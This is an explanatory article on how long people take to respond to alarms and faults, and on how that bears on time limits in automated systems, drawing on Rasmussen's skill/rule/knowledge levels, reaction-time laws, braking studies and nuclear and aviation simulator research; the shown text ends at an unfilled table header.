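# Human Response Times and Time Limits in Human-Automation Tasks: Skill-, Rule- and Knowledge-Based Behaviour

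## What are skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour, and why do they bear on time limits?

Human response time is the time a person takes to notice that something needs an answer, understand it, decide what to do and do it. It matters to designers of automated systems because a machine that warns a person or asks for permission must, after a set time, go ahead, fall back on something safer or treat the answer as missing. Nuclear plants, aircraft and partly automated cars all have such time limits. To judge how long a machine should wait, engineers have often used the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human action into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Roughly, skill-based behaviour is action that practice has made automatic, rule-based behaviour follows a known rule or procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour is action that a person has to work out on the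 spot.

In an invented chemical plant, water cools a reaction vessel and a meter shows the flow of water. The reading starts to fall. Twenty seconds later it crosses a threshold, an alarm sounds, and the operator's screen shows a message that the protection system will cut the feed of chemicals in 60 seconds unless the operator presses a cancel button. Cutting the feed saves the vessel if the cooling has really failed, but loses a day's production unnecessarily if the meter has merely clogged. Real operators have this kind of job. Automatic safety systems react to rather general criteria and will sometimes stop a healthy plant, so Taylor and Rasmussen (1976), in *Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction*, gave the operator the task of protecting the plant from unnecessary safety actions.

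The *time available* runs from the first usable cue to the last moment at which a response still works. That is 80 seconds if the screen shows the sinking reading, and 60 if the alarm is the first cue. The *response time* runs from the first available cue to the required action, and includes noticing, understanding, deciding and pressing the button. If the sinking reading is visible, an operator who looks up at the alarm, checks a second meter and cancels 45 seconds after the alarm has a response time of 65 seconds, because the reading began to sink 20 seconds before the alarm. The *time limit* is the time the design gives the person before the system acts, here 60 seconds. Because people vary, a designer can only estimate how often the response time will exceed the time available.

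The designer of this countdown could not choose its length freely either. Suppose the vessel would overheat 100 seconds after the alarm, and cutting the feed takes 30 seconds to have any effect. Then no countdown longer than 70 seconds is safe, however long the operator needs. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, observed that an operator can protect a plant only if a reasonable delay separates the fault from its consequences. A countdown uses up part of that delay, which usually exists because energy has to build up first, as heat or pressure, or because something has to travel through the pipes.

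### The three levels

Whether 60 seconds is enough depends a good deal on the mental work the operator must do before pressing the button. Rasmussen classified this work in a 1983 paper on models of human performance.

Skill-based behaviour is practised action, such as handwriting or cycling, that runs smoothly without conscious control once the person has formed an intention. Rasmussen stressed that fast movements of this kind cannot depend on seeing an error and correcting it, because the senses are too slow. The body instead acts on an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will behave, and the senses mainly keep that model up to date. People usually cannot say what information they used to guide such actions.

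In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or a written procedure. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, recipe-like instructions or earlier problem solving. Often the person never formulates the goal, which is implicit in the situation that triggers the rule. The person can report the rule, unlike a skill.

When no known rule fits, behaviour becomes knowledge-based. The person has to state a goal explicitly, think up possible plans and test them against the goal. They can test a plan by trying it out or by predicting its effects from their understanding of how the system works, which Rasmussen called a mental model.

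Rasmussen tied each level to a way of reading information. A *signal* is a continuous quantity in space and time, with no meaning beyond its value, and it guides skilled movement. A *sign* refers to a situation or an action by convention or past experience, and it triggers or modifies a rule. People cannot use signs to work out new rules or to predict how a plant will react to a disturbance it has never had before. That requires *symbols*, which stand for the system's functional properties and can be used in reasoning. A 2026 blog post on software operations, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, gives the height of mercury in a thermometer as an everyday example of a signal, a red traffic light as a sign, and a computer service's error log, which somebody has to puzzle over, as symbols.

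The same instrument can provide a signal, a sign or a symbol, depending on what the operator intends and expects rather than on the form of the display. Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter. An operator who adjusts a valve by hand to hold the flow at its set point reads the needle as a signal. If the valve is shut and the meter still shows some flow, the operator's rule may be to recalibrate the meter, and the reading is then a sign. If the reading persists after recalibration, the operator starts to wonder what could produce it, perhaps a leak, and the same reading becomes a symbol.

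If the alarm in the invented plant sounds several times a shift, always because a neighbouring unit draws water, this operator trims the valve almost without a break in conversation, and the countdown hardly matters. If it instead sounds a few times a year, the operator recognises the usual pattern of a clogged meter (low flow on one meter, normal flow on the other, steady temperature in the vessel), recalls the instruction for it, cancels the shutdown and calls a technician. Sixty seconds is probably enough for this, provided the operator has recognised the fault correctly.

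In the awkward version, both meters show low flow, the pumps are running, and the vessel is getting colder instead of hotter. No instruction covers this combination. The reaction may have stalled, leaving unreacted chemicals to build up in the vessel, or the temperature sensor may have failed as well. The operator has to decide what matters most, work out what may be happening inside the equipment, and predict what would happen if the feed were cut or left on. The 60 seconds may run out before the operator has a hypothesis worth testing. If the operator does cancel, the action looks the same to an observer as it does in the version with the clogged meter.

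### How the levels mix

Rasmussen thought a single task could involve more than one level. Under the diagram in his 1983 paper, he noted that the levels interact rather than being alternatives, and that the diagram captures this only crudely. A driver steers by skill, stops at a red light by rule, and may meanwhile be working out another route to a meeting. Conscious thought can also adjust a skill in general terms, as when a driver decides to take more care on a slippery road. Even when an operator reaches for the valve automatically, the alarm acts as a sign that triggers the routine.

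Rasmussen wrote that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is "not quite distinct". It depends largely on the person's training and attention at the time. He compared his levels with psychologist Paul Fitts's three phases of learning, in which a learner first thinks a task through, then builds up associations and finally performs it automatically. The 1974 report illustrates this with a comic monologue by a learner driver about speed, throttle and clutch. Some months later, the driver only notices that it is time to change gear and does the rest without attention. Thinking about an automatic skill can also disrupt it. Rasmussen gives the example of coded bicycle locks in Denmark. An owner who stopped to think about the code might be unable to open the lock until they looked away and thought of something else.

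Training therefore reduces the number of steps between cue and action. In the 1974 report, Rasmussen listed the steps a novice must go through: detect that something needs attention, observe, identify the state of the plant, interpret what it implies, choose a goal, define the task, plan a procedure and carry it out. Skilled operators skip most of these steps. During the start-up of a power-station boiler, they often went straight from seeing the state of the plant to naming the task and then doing it. They hardly read the instruments, and instead checked the control panel for yes-or-no answers to confirm what they already suspected.

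Shortcuts of this kind are fast but can be wrong. Taylor and Rasmussen give an example from the 1965 power blackout in the United States. An operator's instructions were to disconnect the load to save the generator if the frequency meter fell below 58 cycles per second. An operator who has only ever seen such readings from a faulty meter may reasonably replace this instruction with another, to recalibrate the meter. That would have been timed as a prompt response, but at one stage of the blackout it led to the loss of a generator.

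During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the operators looked for a rule that did not exist. Rasmussen quoted from their testimony to Congress. One operator, Frederick, saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure, and took it to mean that the system held too much water. He explained that he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure, and that the procedure was based on the accidents the designers had anticipated. The reactor was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open. Frederick read the gauge as a sign when he needed to read it as a symbol. His colleague Faust described the crew considering several procedures, none of which covered what was happening, and "still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

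The crew's behaviour is hard to classify as a single type, because the situation called for knowledge-based behaviour but the operators were still trying to follow rules. They spent some of their response time looking for a rule when none applied. Any measurement of how long people take in unfamiliar situations will include some of this searching as well as the time they spend reasoning.

### Rare accidents and the Risø laboratory

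The classification grew out of work on nuclear safety. Rasmussen joined the Danish Atomic Energy Commission's research establishment at Risø in 1956 and headed its electronics department from 1962 to 1987 (Andersen, *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*). The department was concerned early on with whether reactor instruments would work. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) describes how Rasmussen's focus moved from the instruments to the people in the control room. A designer cannot foresee every rare combination of faults, and installing extra equipment for each one may not be economical, but a human operator is flexible enough to cope with some of them. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, concluded that in certain circumstances the designer has to rely on an intelligent operator to identify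 and correct abnormal plant behaviour.

To find out how operators do this, researchers watched them work. Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, lists field studies of electronics technicians tracing faults and of operators running a conventional power plant, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. In some of these studies, the researchers asked people to think aloud. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, reported that power-station operators seldom mentioned numbers and described their reasoning in detail only when something unfamiliar turned up. He explained this with a model of two cooperating mental systems. One works subconsciously, handles a lot of information at once and runs the familiar routines. The other is conscious, handles one thing at a time at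 limited speed, and is used when the routines fail.

By then, designers were worried about accidents of extremely low probability. As production units grew larger, even a failure that nobody had ever seen could be serious enough to matter, and engineers could not improve a control room by trial and error when such events almost never happened. Rasmussen had already described in 1974 what this means for the operator. He assumed that in a well-designed plant, the more dangerous an event is, the less often it occurs. Frequent tasks carry little risk and become automatic, while less frequent ones draw on experience or written instructions. In the rarest and most dangerous events, operators have to improvise by reasoning from their understanding of the plant. If this is also the slowest kind of thinking, operators will think most slowly in the worst emergencies.

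In the *Hybrid Model* paper, Rasmussen argued that the usual problem in process plants is whether operators will switch to the appropriate way of thinking under actual working conditions, not whether they are able to do the task. Established routines are efficient nearly all the time, and people hold on to them.

### From levels to seconds

None of this gives a designer a specific length for a countdown. In the introduction to the 1983 paper, Rasmussen complained of "premature attempts" to quantify human performance, particularly in reliability engineering, where the need for predictions was pressing. In support, he cited a passage from Plato about clever men who think measurement applies to everything and so group different kinds of things together.

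Rasmussen wanted detailed models, preferably quantitative ones, for well-defined categories of behaviour, and a qualitative framework to show where each model applied. He thought general quantitative models of skill-based behaviour were possible and already existed. Highly trained people have adapted so closely to their task that a model of their performance is largely a model of the task. Knowledge-based behaviour, by contrast, depends on the particular person's preferences, experience and state of training. Rasmussen also pointed out that skill- and rule-based performance are the easiest to model and to test in experiments. Good data are therefore likely to accumulate for routine cases, where time limits are seldom the problem.

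Taylor and Rasmussen rejected the use of a stress correction to extend routine error rates to emergencies. If an operator meets a task often and answers it with a single practised response, they argued, the failures recorded there have "no relation" to the chance of failure when the same task comes up rarely, as part of an emergency, and the operator has to think it through. The outward task is the same, but the operator uses a different mental process to reach the answer. Their argument was about errors, but it seems to apply to response times too. The time an operator needs for a weekly drill is a poor guide to the time the same operator would need on meeting that fault unprepared.

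The 1983 paper attaches no durations to the three levels. The nearest it comes is a result from experiments in which people track a target that swings back and forth. When the target reaches somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second, they stop correcting their errors and start generating the movement as a pattern. This result concerns how skilled movement works, not how long anyone takes to diagnose a fault. Rasmussen used the levels mainly in designing displays. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) set a basic goal that an interface should not force people to a higher level of processing than their task demands.

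Still, Rasmussen's 1974 report comes close to linking the levels of behaviour to time. He wrote that when an operator has to fall back on conscious identification and interpretation, "speed of operation will seriously decrease", but he did not say by how much. Designers who had to set a time limit made the natural inference that people need longer at higher levels of behaviour.

This hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, which is very plausible, is that the same person facing the same alarm will usually respond fastest from practice, more slowly by following a procedure, and most slowly by reasoning. But a designer needs something closer to the strong form, which is that a task's level (skill, rule or knowledge) predicts response time well enough to set a time limit for people and plants that nobody has measured.

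There are reasons to doubt the strong form even before looking at any data. A written procedure with dozens of steps can take longer to follow than a short piece of reasoning. Operators can also sometimes act on an unfamiliar fault before diagnosing it. Rasmussen noted in 1974 that an operator can restore a plant's power balance by reducing the power input, whatever upset the balance, and look for the cause once the plant is safe. The levels also overlap, and one operator may respond by rule to an alarm that another has to reason about. Engineers later attached durations to the levels, and others tested statistically whether the levels predicted who responded in time. For either purpose, someone first had to assign each response to a level, which could not be done from response times alone.

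## How fast are simple and practised responses?

Most measurements of human speed come from the routine end of Rasmussen's scale. In the simplest laboratory experiment, a person rests a finger on a button and presses it as soon as a light comes on. The *reaction time*, measured from the signal to the start of the response, is about a quarter of a second for most adults.

### Simple and choice reactions

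In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders set out to measure how much of a person's response time is spent thinking. He built an instrument with a turning cylinder and a tuning fork. According to *Moving beyond the pros and cons of automating cognitive testing*, it recorded the time between a coloured light, letter or sound and a person's answer by hand or voice. He timed a simple reaction, timed the task again with one mental step added, and took the difference as the duration of that step.

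In one of these experiments, the person answered a red light with the right hand and a white light with the left. A nineteenth-century journal report, *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, states that this choice added 0.154 seconds to the response time. When the person only had to repeat whichever of two vowels Donders had spoken, the choice added 0.056 seconds.

Psychologists still use Donders's categories. In a *simple* reaction there is one known signal and one known response, and only the moment is uncertain. In a *choice* reaction there are several possible signals, each with its own response. (In a third type, go/no-go, the person responds only if the signal appears.)

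*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,469 adults in New Zealand who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their mean response time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Response times increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age. Other large studies have reported means of up to nearly 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that slow computer equipment explains part of the variation.

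Nearly all the same people also took a choice test, which the same team describes in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015). They pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. The mean response time rose to 550 milliseconds. Subtracting the simple reaction time, following Donders' method, leaves 319 milliseconds for the extra mental work.

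Subtraction is valid only if the added step leaves everything else in the task unchanged, which is doubtful here. Telling a blue P from a blue F is visually harder than noticing a bull's-eye, and the program sped up the sequence whenever people did well, so the 319 milliseconds include more than the time taken to choose a button.

### How the number of options matters

In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman put the effect of choice into a formula. For *n* equally likely options, the Hick-Hyman law is

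RT = a + b log₂(n)

Here RT is the mean reaction time, *a* is the part that does not depend on the number of options, and *b* is the time added by each doubling of that number. The logarithm measures uncertainty in bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one option. Suppose *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds. With two options there is one bit of uncertainty, so the reaction takes 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 seconds. With eight options there are three bits, so it takes 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.65 seconds.

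*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) describes Hick's original experiments. Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and gave each finger a Morse key. Every five seconds a random lamp lit up, and the person pressed the matching key. Hick was the only participant in the first experiment, and he had already done more than 8,000 practice trials. His response times fitted log(n + 1) slightly better than log(n), where n is the number of lamps that could light. He explained the extra 1 as uncertainty about whether any lamp would light.

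Hyman also made some signals more frequent than others. In that case, the average uncertainty, H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), replaces the logarithm, where pᵢ is the probability of each signal. If one of two lamps lights nine times out of ten, H is only 0.47 bits, and with the same constants the mean reaction time falls from 0.35 to 0.27 seconds, because people can often guess which lamp will light.

The law holds best between about one and four bits, or two to sixteen equally likely options. With more options it usually predicts times that are too long. The slope *b* also varies widely with the task. Liu and colleagues put it at about 200 milliseconds per bit for Hick's lamps and keys, but close to zero when people read numerals aloud or rest their fingers on vibrators and press whichever one buzzes. In those tasks the signal almost directly indicates the response. *Age-related dedifferentiation of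 cognitive and motor slowing* reports a pilot test with six young adults in which the slope was 31 milliseconds per bit when people pressed the button that lit up and 68 when they pressed the one opposite.

Practice also flattens the slope. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, two months of training cut it from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. In another, after more than 75,000 trials, response times were almost the same for 31 signals as for 1,023. The extent of this effect is disputed, since *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites two experiments in which the number of options still affected response time after 5,000 and 15,000 trials. Either way, practice moves a task that starts as a lookup (which key goes with which lamp) some way towards Rasmussen's skill-based behaviour.

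Applying the formula to a control room by counting the alarms would be a mistake. With 1,024 equally likely alarms and the constants above, it gives 0.2 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.7 seconds. Even if the law held for that many alternatives, this would be the time to press a key that the operator already knew was right for that alarm. Liu and colleagues think the law is rarely relevant even to ordinary computer interfaces, where people spend their time searching the screen and deciding.

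### Quick answers and correct answers

A reaction time means little without an error rate. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first demonstration of the tradeoff in choices to 1911, when people judged which of two lines was longer and their accuracy varied with the time they took.

The leading explanation is that people gather evidence bit by bit and respond when the total in favour of one answer reaches a threshold. The evidence is noisy, and a high threshold gives the noise time to average out, so answers are slower but more often right. A short run of misleading evidence can trigger the wrong answer if the threshold is low. People can move the threshold to suit what the task seems to reward.

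*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes an experiment in which 20 psychology students in Basel judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. In some blocks of trials they saw a reprimand on the screen for errors, and in others for taking longer than 0.8 seconds. On easy trials, the pressure for speed cut the mean time from 0.63 to 0.49 seconds and accuracy from 95% to 85%. On hard trials, it cut the mean time from 0.75 to 0.52 seconds and accuracy from 86% to 75%. The same students did the same task in both conditions, so neither set of times can be treated as the time the task takes.

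A time limit pushes people to respond faster. Experimenters use deadlines for this purpose, but Heitz warns that a deadline set too short encourages guessing. In one of his experiments, with deadlines between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, the fastest answers were right about half the time, no better than chance. These numbers do not carry over to a 60-second countdown, but the same problem can arise there. If operators still press a button in time after a designer shortens the countdown, they may not have had long enough to choose the right one, so the designer also has to check whether they chose correctly.

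### Second signals and long watches

Alarms often come in clusters, and a person who is still dealing with one signal is slow to answer the next. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* describes the standard experiment, in which two signals arrive a short time apart and the person must choose a button for each. The first response usually takes as long as normal, but the second gets slower as the gap between the signals shrinks. The common explanation is that some mental step, probably choosing the response, can handle only one task at a time, so the second task has to wait.

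The delay can reach half a second or more even for simple button presses. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* equates this to about 7 metres of extra travel for a car at 30 miles per hour. The delay is short-lived, though. According to *Multitasking*, a paper on driving with extra tasks, the second response stops getting faster once the gap reaches about 400 milliseconds. The same paper cites driving experiments in which a mixed stream of other tasks affected braking for up to 11.5 seconds, too long for a brief queue to explain. One suggestion is that switching between tasks has its own, longer-lasting effect.

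On long, uneventful watches, people begin to miss the rare signals they are monitoring for. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and Norman Mackworth studied it in 1948. Marc Green writes in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, an article for people who reconstruct road accidents, that the decline typically starts within half an hour. He also expects responses to slow after long periods at the wheel and in the early morning, when people are least alert.

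Laboratory reaction times include almost none of this. The simple test in New Zealand lasted about four minutes, with a new signal every second or two. The averages also leave out missed signals, because a response that never came has no duration. If operators miss one alarm in ten and answer the rest in two seconds, their mean response time is still two seconds.

### Braking

Braking is a practised response that researchers have often timed outside the laboratory. Green reviewed the published measurements in 2000 and concluded that reaction time depended most on whether the driver expected to brake. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) gives his estimates as 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something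 suddenly entering the driver's path.

Each of these figures depends on when timing began. Green's later article critically examines a much-cited 1986 experiment in which Olson and Sivak told 64 drivers only that they were taking part in a study of driver behaviour. After 10 to 15 minutes on a quiet rural road, each driver came over a hill and found a block of foam in the lane about 46 metres ahead. Instruments recorded where the driver released the accelerator and braked. The driver then went over the route again and pointed out where they had first been able to see the block. The experimenters calculated the response time from the distance between that point and where the driver had responded. The median was about 1.1 seconds.

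The response time was measured from when the driver saw the block, as far as the driver could tell afterwards. Measuring from the first available cue would include any time the block was visible but unnoticed. Green lists other reasons why these drivers were quick. It was daylight, they had an experimenter in the back seat, and the block lay straight ahead, where they were probably looking. He puts the typical mean at about 1.5 seconds when a vehicle or pedestrian comes in from the side. He gives the same mean for an experiment in Lerner's *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, in which unsuspecting people drove their own cars on real roads.

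Heikki Summala made the main objection to Green's three numbers, replying in the same year that they did not account for urgency. If a collision is close enough, drivers can respond to even a highly unexpected event in a second or less. Later evidence mostly supports Summala. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of experiments in which the car in front brakes. The average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds between studies, and the time gap the experimenters chose between the two cars at the start of braking could explain 88% of that variation.

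Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured urgency by how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view, relative to its current size. This rate is approximately v/D, where v is the closing speed and D is the distance to the vehicle. At 10 metres per second and 60 metres, it is 0.17 per second. At the same speed and 30 metres, it is 0.33 per second, and the cars would collide in three seconds. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after this rate passed a threshold, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) still bases its analysis of timing on this kind of account.

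So a driver who brakes three seconds after the brake lights ahead come on may not be slow at all. For the first two seconds there may have been little reason to brake hard. This is awkward for a designer who counts the time available from the first usable cue, because an early but undramatic cue adds to the time available on paper, while people may simply wait until the situation looks urgent. (Take-over times in automated cars also shrink when drivers have less time.)

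Markkula and colleagues left out 11 events in which the driver was still looking away from the road at collision or closest approach, and another 13 in which the driver's eyes had been closed. Leaving them out was reasonable for a study of how people brake once they are looking, but anyone setting a time limit has to include those drivers.

### The long tail

Response times cluster at the fast end and spread out at the slow end, so their distribution is *skewed to the right*. Nerves and muscles set a minimum, but there is no maximum, because a person can always look away, hesitate or be busy with something else. The first two blocks of the Basel experiment and Olson and Sivak's results both show this skew.

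| Task | Fast responses | Median | Slow responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging moving dots, speed stressed | 0.36 s (10th percentile) | 0.49 s | 0.69 s (90th percentile) |
| Judging moving dots, accuracy stressed | 0.51 s (10th percentile) | 0.67 s | 1.04 s (90th percentile) |
| Braking for a foam block | 0.8 s (5th percentile) | 1.1 s | 1.6 s (95th percentile) |

In the second row, the slow responses lie 0.37 seconds above the median and the fast ones only 0.16 seconds below it. (Green gives the last figure for the foam block as 1.6 seconds in one place and 1.8 in another.)

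A time limit equal to the median response time is too short for half the operators. Slow responses raise the mean above the median, but a limit equal to the mean is still far too short. Suppose five operators take 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.7 seconds. The median is 1.1 seconds and the mean is 1.4, and a limit of 1.4 seconds is too short for one operator in five. That operator needs a limit of 2.7 seconds, nearly twice the mean.

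Even the 95th percentile leaves out one response in twenty, and it is hard to estimate. Among Olson and Sivak's 64 drivers, the slowest 5% were about three people. A designer who wants a limit that 999 people in 1,000 will meet cannot get it from an experiment of that size and has to assume a mathematical shape for the tail of the distribution, such as the lognormal curve that engineers have used for control-room crews. But *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* notes that reaction times have repeatedly failed to fit any of the common statistical distributions.

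Laboratory software often excludes the slowest responses as well. The program used in New Zealand counted simple reactions slower than one second, and choice reactions slower than 1.25 seconds, as misses.

People who are quick on average still respond slowly sometimes, so selecting them would not remove the problem. In the New Zealand choice test, people's averages had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, while a typical person's own responses had a standard deviation of 162 milliseconds from trial to trial.

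### What these figures leave out

If the operator in the invented chemical plant already knew that the meter had clogged, choosing between two buttons would take about half a second. Nearly all of the 60-second countdown is for working out what the signal is, what it means and which button to press. In the laboratory, the experimenter tells people all this in advance.

It is hard to time how quickly a person notices a fault when no signal marks it. Engström and colleagues describe a driver on a main road who has right of way as another car approaches the junction from a side road at a steady speed. The other car is visible long before it fails to give way, and at first it looks like any car that is about to stop, so there is no obvious moment to start timing the driver's response.

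A driver may see something without understanding it. In Green's example, a few red and white dots ahead on a dark road may be the reflective tape on a lorry. Working out what the dots are and how far away they are takes longer than braking for a block of foam in daylight, and the time varies much more between people.

Even a driver who fully understands the situation may not know what to do. For example, a lorry may be blocking the whole road when it is too late to stop, with a ditch to one side and oncoming traffic to the other. Green writes that such drivers often hesitate for a very long time, and that some hit the lorry without responding at all. Investigators then tend to assume that the driver was asleep.

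## How long do people take to recognise, diagnose and plan?

Writers often give times for Rasmussen's three levels: about a second for skill-based behaviour, seconds to minutes for rule-based behaviour, and minutes to hours for knowledge-based behaviour. These ranges are best read as order-of-magnitude guesses, because they have no clear origin and do not seem to be based on measurements. Rasmussen's 1983 paper gives no durations, and neither does Stanton's summary of the levels in *Alarm initiated activities*.

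They resemble a time scale that Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, set out in a 1990 book. Newell sorted human action by powers of ten. He argued that each step on the scale is built from several operations of the step below, and so takes roughly ten times as long. Events in nerve cells and small neural circuits take up to about a hundredth of a second. A single deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, a simple operation about one second, and a small self-contained task, such as making one change to a text, about ten seconds. Newell called the range from minutes to hours the rational band, where an observer can predict behaviour mainly from what the person wants and knows.

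Rasmussen's levels do not map onto this scale, because Newell sorted actions by how long they last and Rasmussen by how a person arrives at them. A pilot can fly by hand for an hour, nearly all of it skill-based, while a single knowledge-based inference about an unfamiliar fault may take five seconds. Quoting a range like "minutes to hours" confuses the time for one decision with the time for a whole job.

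### Decisions with a procedure

Researchers timed reactor crews' responses to simulated accidents as early as 1982. More recent work breaks a response into small tasks and times each one. *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report, uses twelve elementary tasks, such as looking for information on the control boards or setting a value. Two of them, deciding based on a procedure and deciding when no procedure is available, roughly match Rasmussen's rule-based and knowledge-based levels. The match is loose because an operator without a written procedure may still remember a rule that fits.

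The times come from 20 professional operators, most of them licensed and working at nuclear plants, and 20 nuclear engineering students at Chosun University in South Korea. Each person worked alone, with written procedures, on a computer simulation of a simplified reactor. The table gives the professionals' times for decisions based on a procedure.

| Procedure | Decisions timed | Mean | Standard deviation | Longest |
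|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic start-up | 93 | 10.6 s | 19.5 s | 124 s |
| Start-up with manual control rods | 161 | 13.4 s | 31.7 s | 193 s |
| Start-up with manual feedwater | 122 | 16.2 s | 38.3 s | 345 s |
| Normal shutdown | 89 | 5.8 s | 11.2 s | 106 s |
| Rapid shutdown after a fault | 379 | 5.5 s | 8.0 s | 65 s |
| Burst tube in a steam generator | 48 | 4.1 s | 2.6 s | 13 s |
| Loss of feedwater | 24 | 6.0 s | 5.1 s | 23 s |

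A decision of this kind usually takes several seconds, though one took nearly six minutes. The averages are highest in routine start-ups and lowest after faults, possibly because operators starting up a reactor have to wait for it to reach some value, while emergency procedures mostly consist of quick checks. Students were usually slower than professionals. During a rapid shutdown, students took 19.6 seconds on average to set a value on the control boards, while professionals took 8.0 seconds.

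To simulate operators, an analyst needs the whole distribution of times. Park and colleagues tested 13 standard curves, including the normal, lognormal and Weibull, against each set of times. For the professionals' decisions with a procedure, no curve fitted in six of the seven rows of the table. In the seventh, loss of feedwater, the lognormal and several others fitted, but that row has only 24 decisions, and a small sample can rarely rule out a curve. *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives*, by Park, Yang and colleagues, found that curves fitted more often in abnormal and emergency procedures than in standard ones. That finding has the same problem, because the two emergency procedures supplied the fewest observations.

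Where no distribution fitted the data, Park and colleagues assumed a normal one, which describes the start-up with manual feedwater poorly. A normal curve with a mean of 16.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 38.3 seconds puts about a third of decisions below zero seconds, unless the analyst cuts it off at the shortest recorded time. It also makes a decision of 345 seconds practically impossible, although one operator took that long, and errors in the slow tail matter most when setting a time limit.

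The experiment produced no times for decisions without a procedure, because the operators always had one and Park and colleagues left that category out. Yang, Boring and Park (2025), in *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, added data from 16 professionals and 16 students on a second simulator, and also sorted the work into categories from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. One of the Korean categories, interpreting the situation, covers diagnosis and prediction, but it yielded only 15 observations from each group. Ten of the 13 curves fitted both sets, mainly because 15 observations are too few to rule many out. Yang and colleagues left out another category, which includes "unguided response planning". Both classifications therefore include something like knowledge-based behaviour, but neither analysis gave a time for planning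 without guidance.

### When the procedure runs out

This gap matters mainly in emergencies that procedures do not cover. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) looked for such emergencies in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They filmed up to 11 crews from each of two nuclear plants handling two emergencies on training simulators, for a total of 38 cases, and analysed what the crews said and did.

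In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor's cooling circuit into the system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. At one plant, the emergency procedure included a step to find and isolate the leak, but crews had to work out how. The other plant had a suitable procedure, but crews could not always reach it by following the steps they had been given. Most crews searched for the leak anyway, using diagrams and alarm printouts. They also had to keep working through the main procedure, because it led to cooling the plant down. Balancing the two tasks was among the hardest parts of the exercise.

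In the other emergency, the plant lost its normal cooling and also had a leaking relief valve, for which the procedures gave no guidance. The crews' attempts to restore cooling were also changing conditions in the reactor, so they had to notice that these attempts could not account for all the instrument readings. Most did. In one version, crews also had to decide whether to start a safety system by hand, but most did not realise that the procedure left this choice to them. The majority let conditions worsen until the plant reached a point for which they had explicit instructions. Their response time would have depended largely on when the plant reached that point, so it would have shown little about how fast they could think.

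In each scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues aimed to document the crews' reasoning, not to time it. Timing would also have been hard because crews kept switching between following the procedure, questioning it and reasoning about the leak.

People can take a long time to act on a fault after noticing it. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which eye movements showed that people looked at a fault many times before doing anything about it. Most likely, they were still dealing with another fault and wanted to finish that first.

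Writing more procedures only partly solves the problem. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can now get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each.

### Pilots with unexpected faults

A pilot may also know the right procedure and fail to recognise that it applies. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, which training had given them little practice in recognising, the pilots often struggled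 or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* adds that they also took longer to respond to the surprising events.

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, timed light-aircraft pilots in two experiments for the US Federal Aviation Administration, one with 29 pilots and one with 24. The simulator imitated a Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. The experimenters told the pilots that the study was about routine autopilot use. During the flight, the autopilot or an instrument it relied on failed four times, about 15 minutes apart. The results below are for the group of 24.

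| Fault | Time until | Median | Slowest pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
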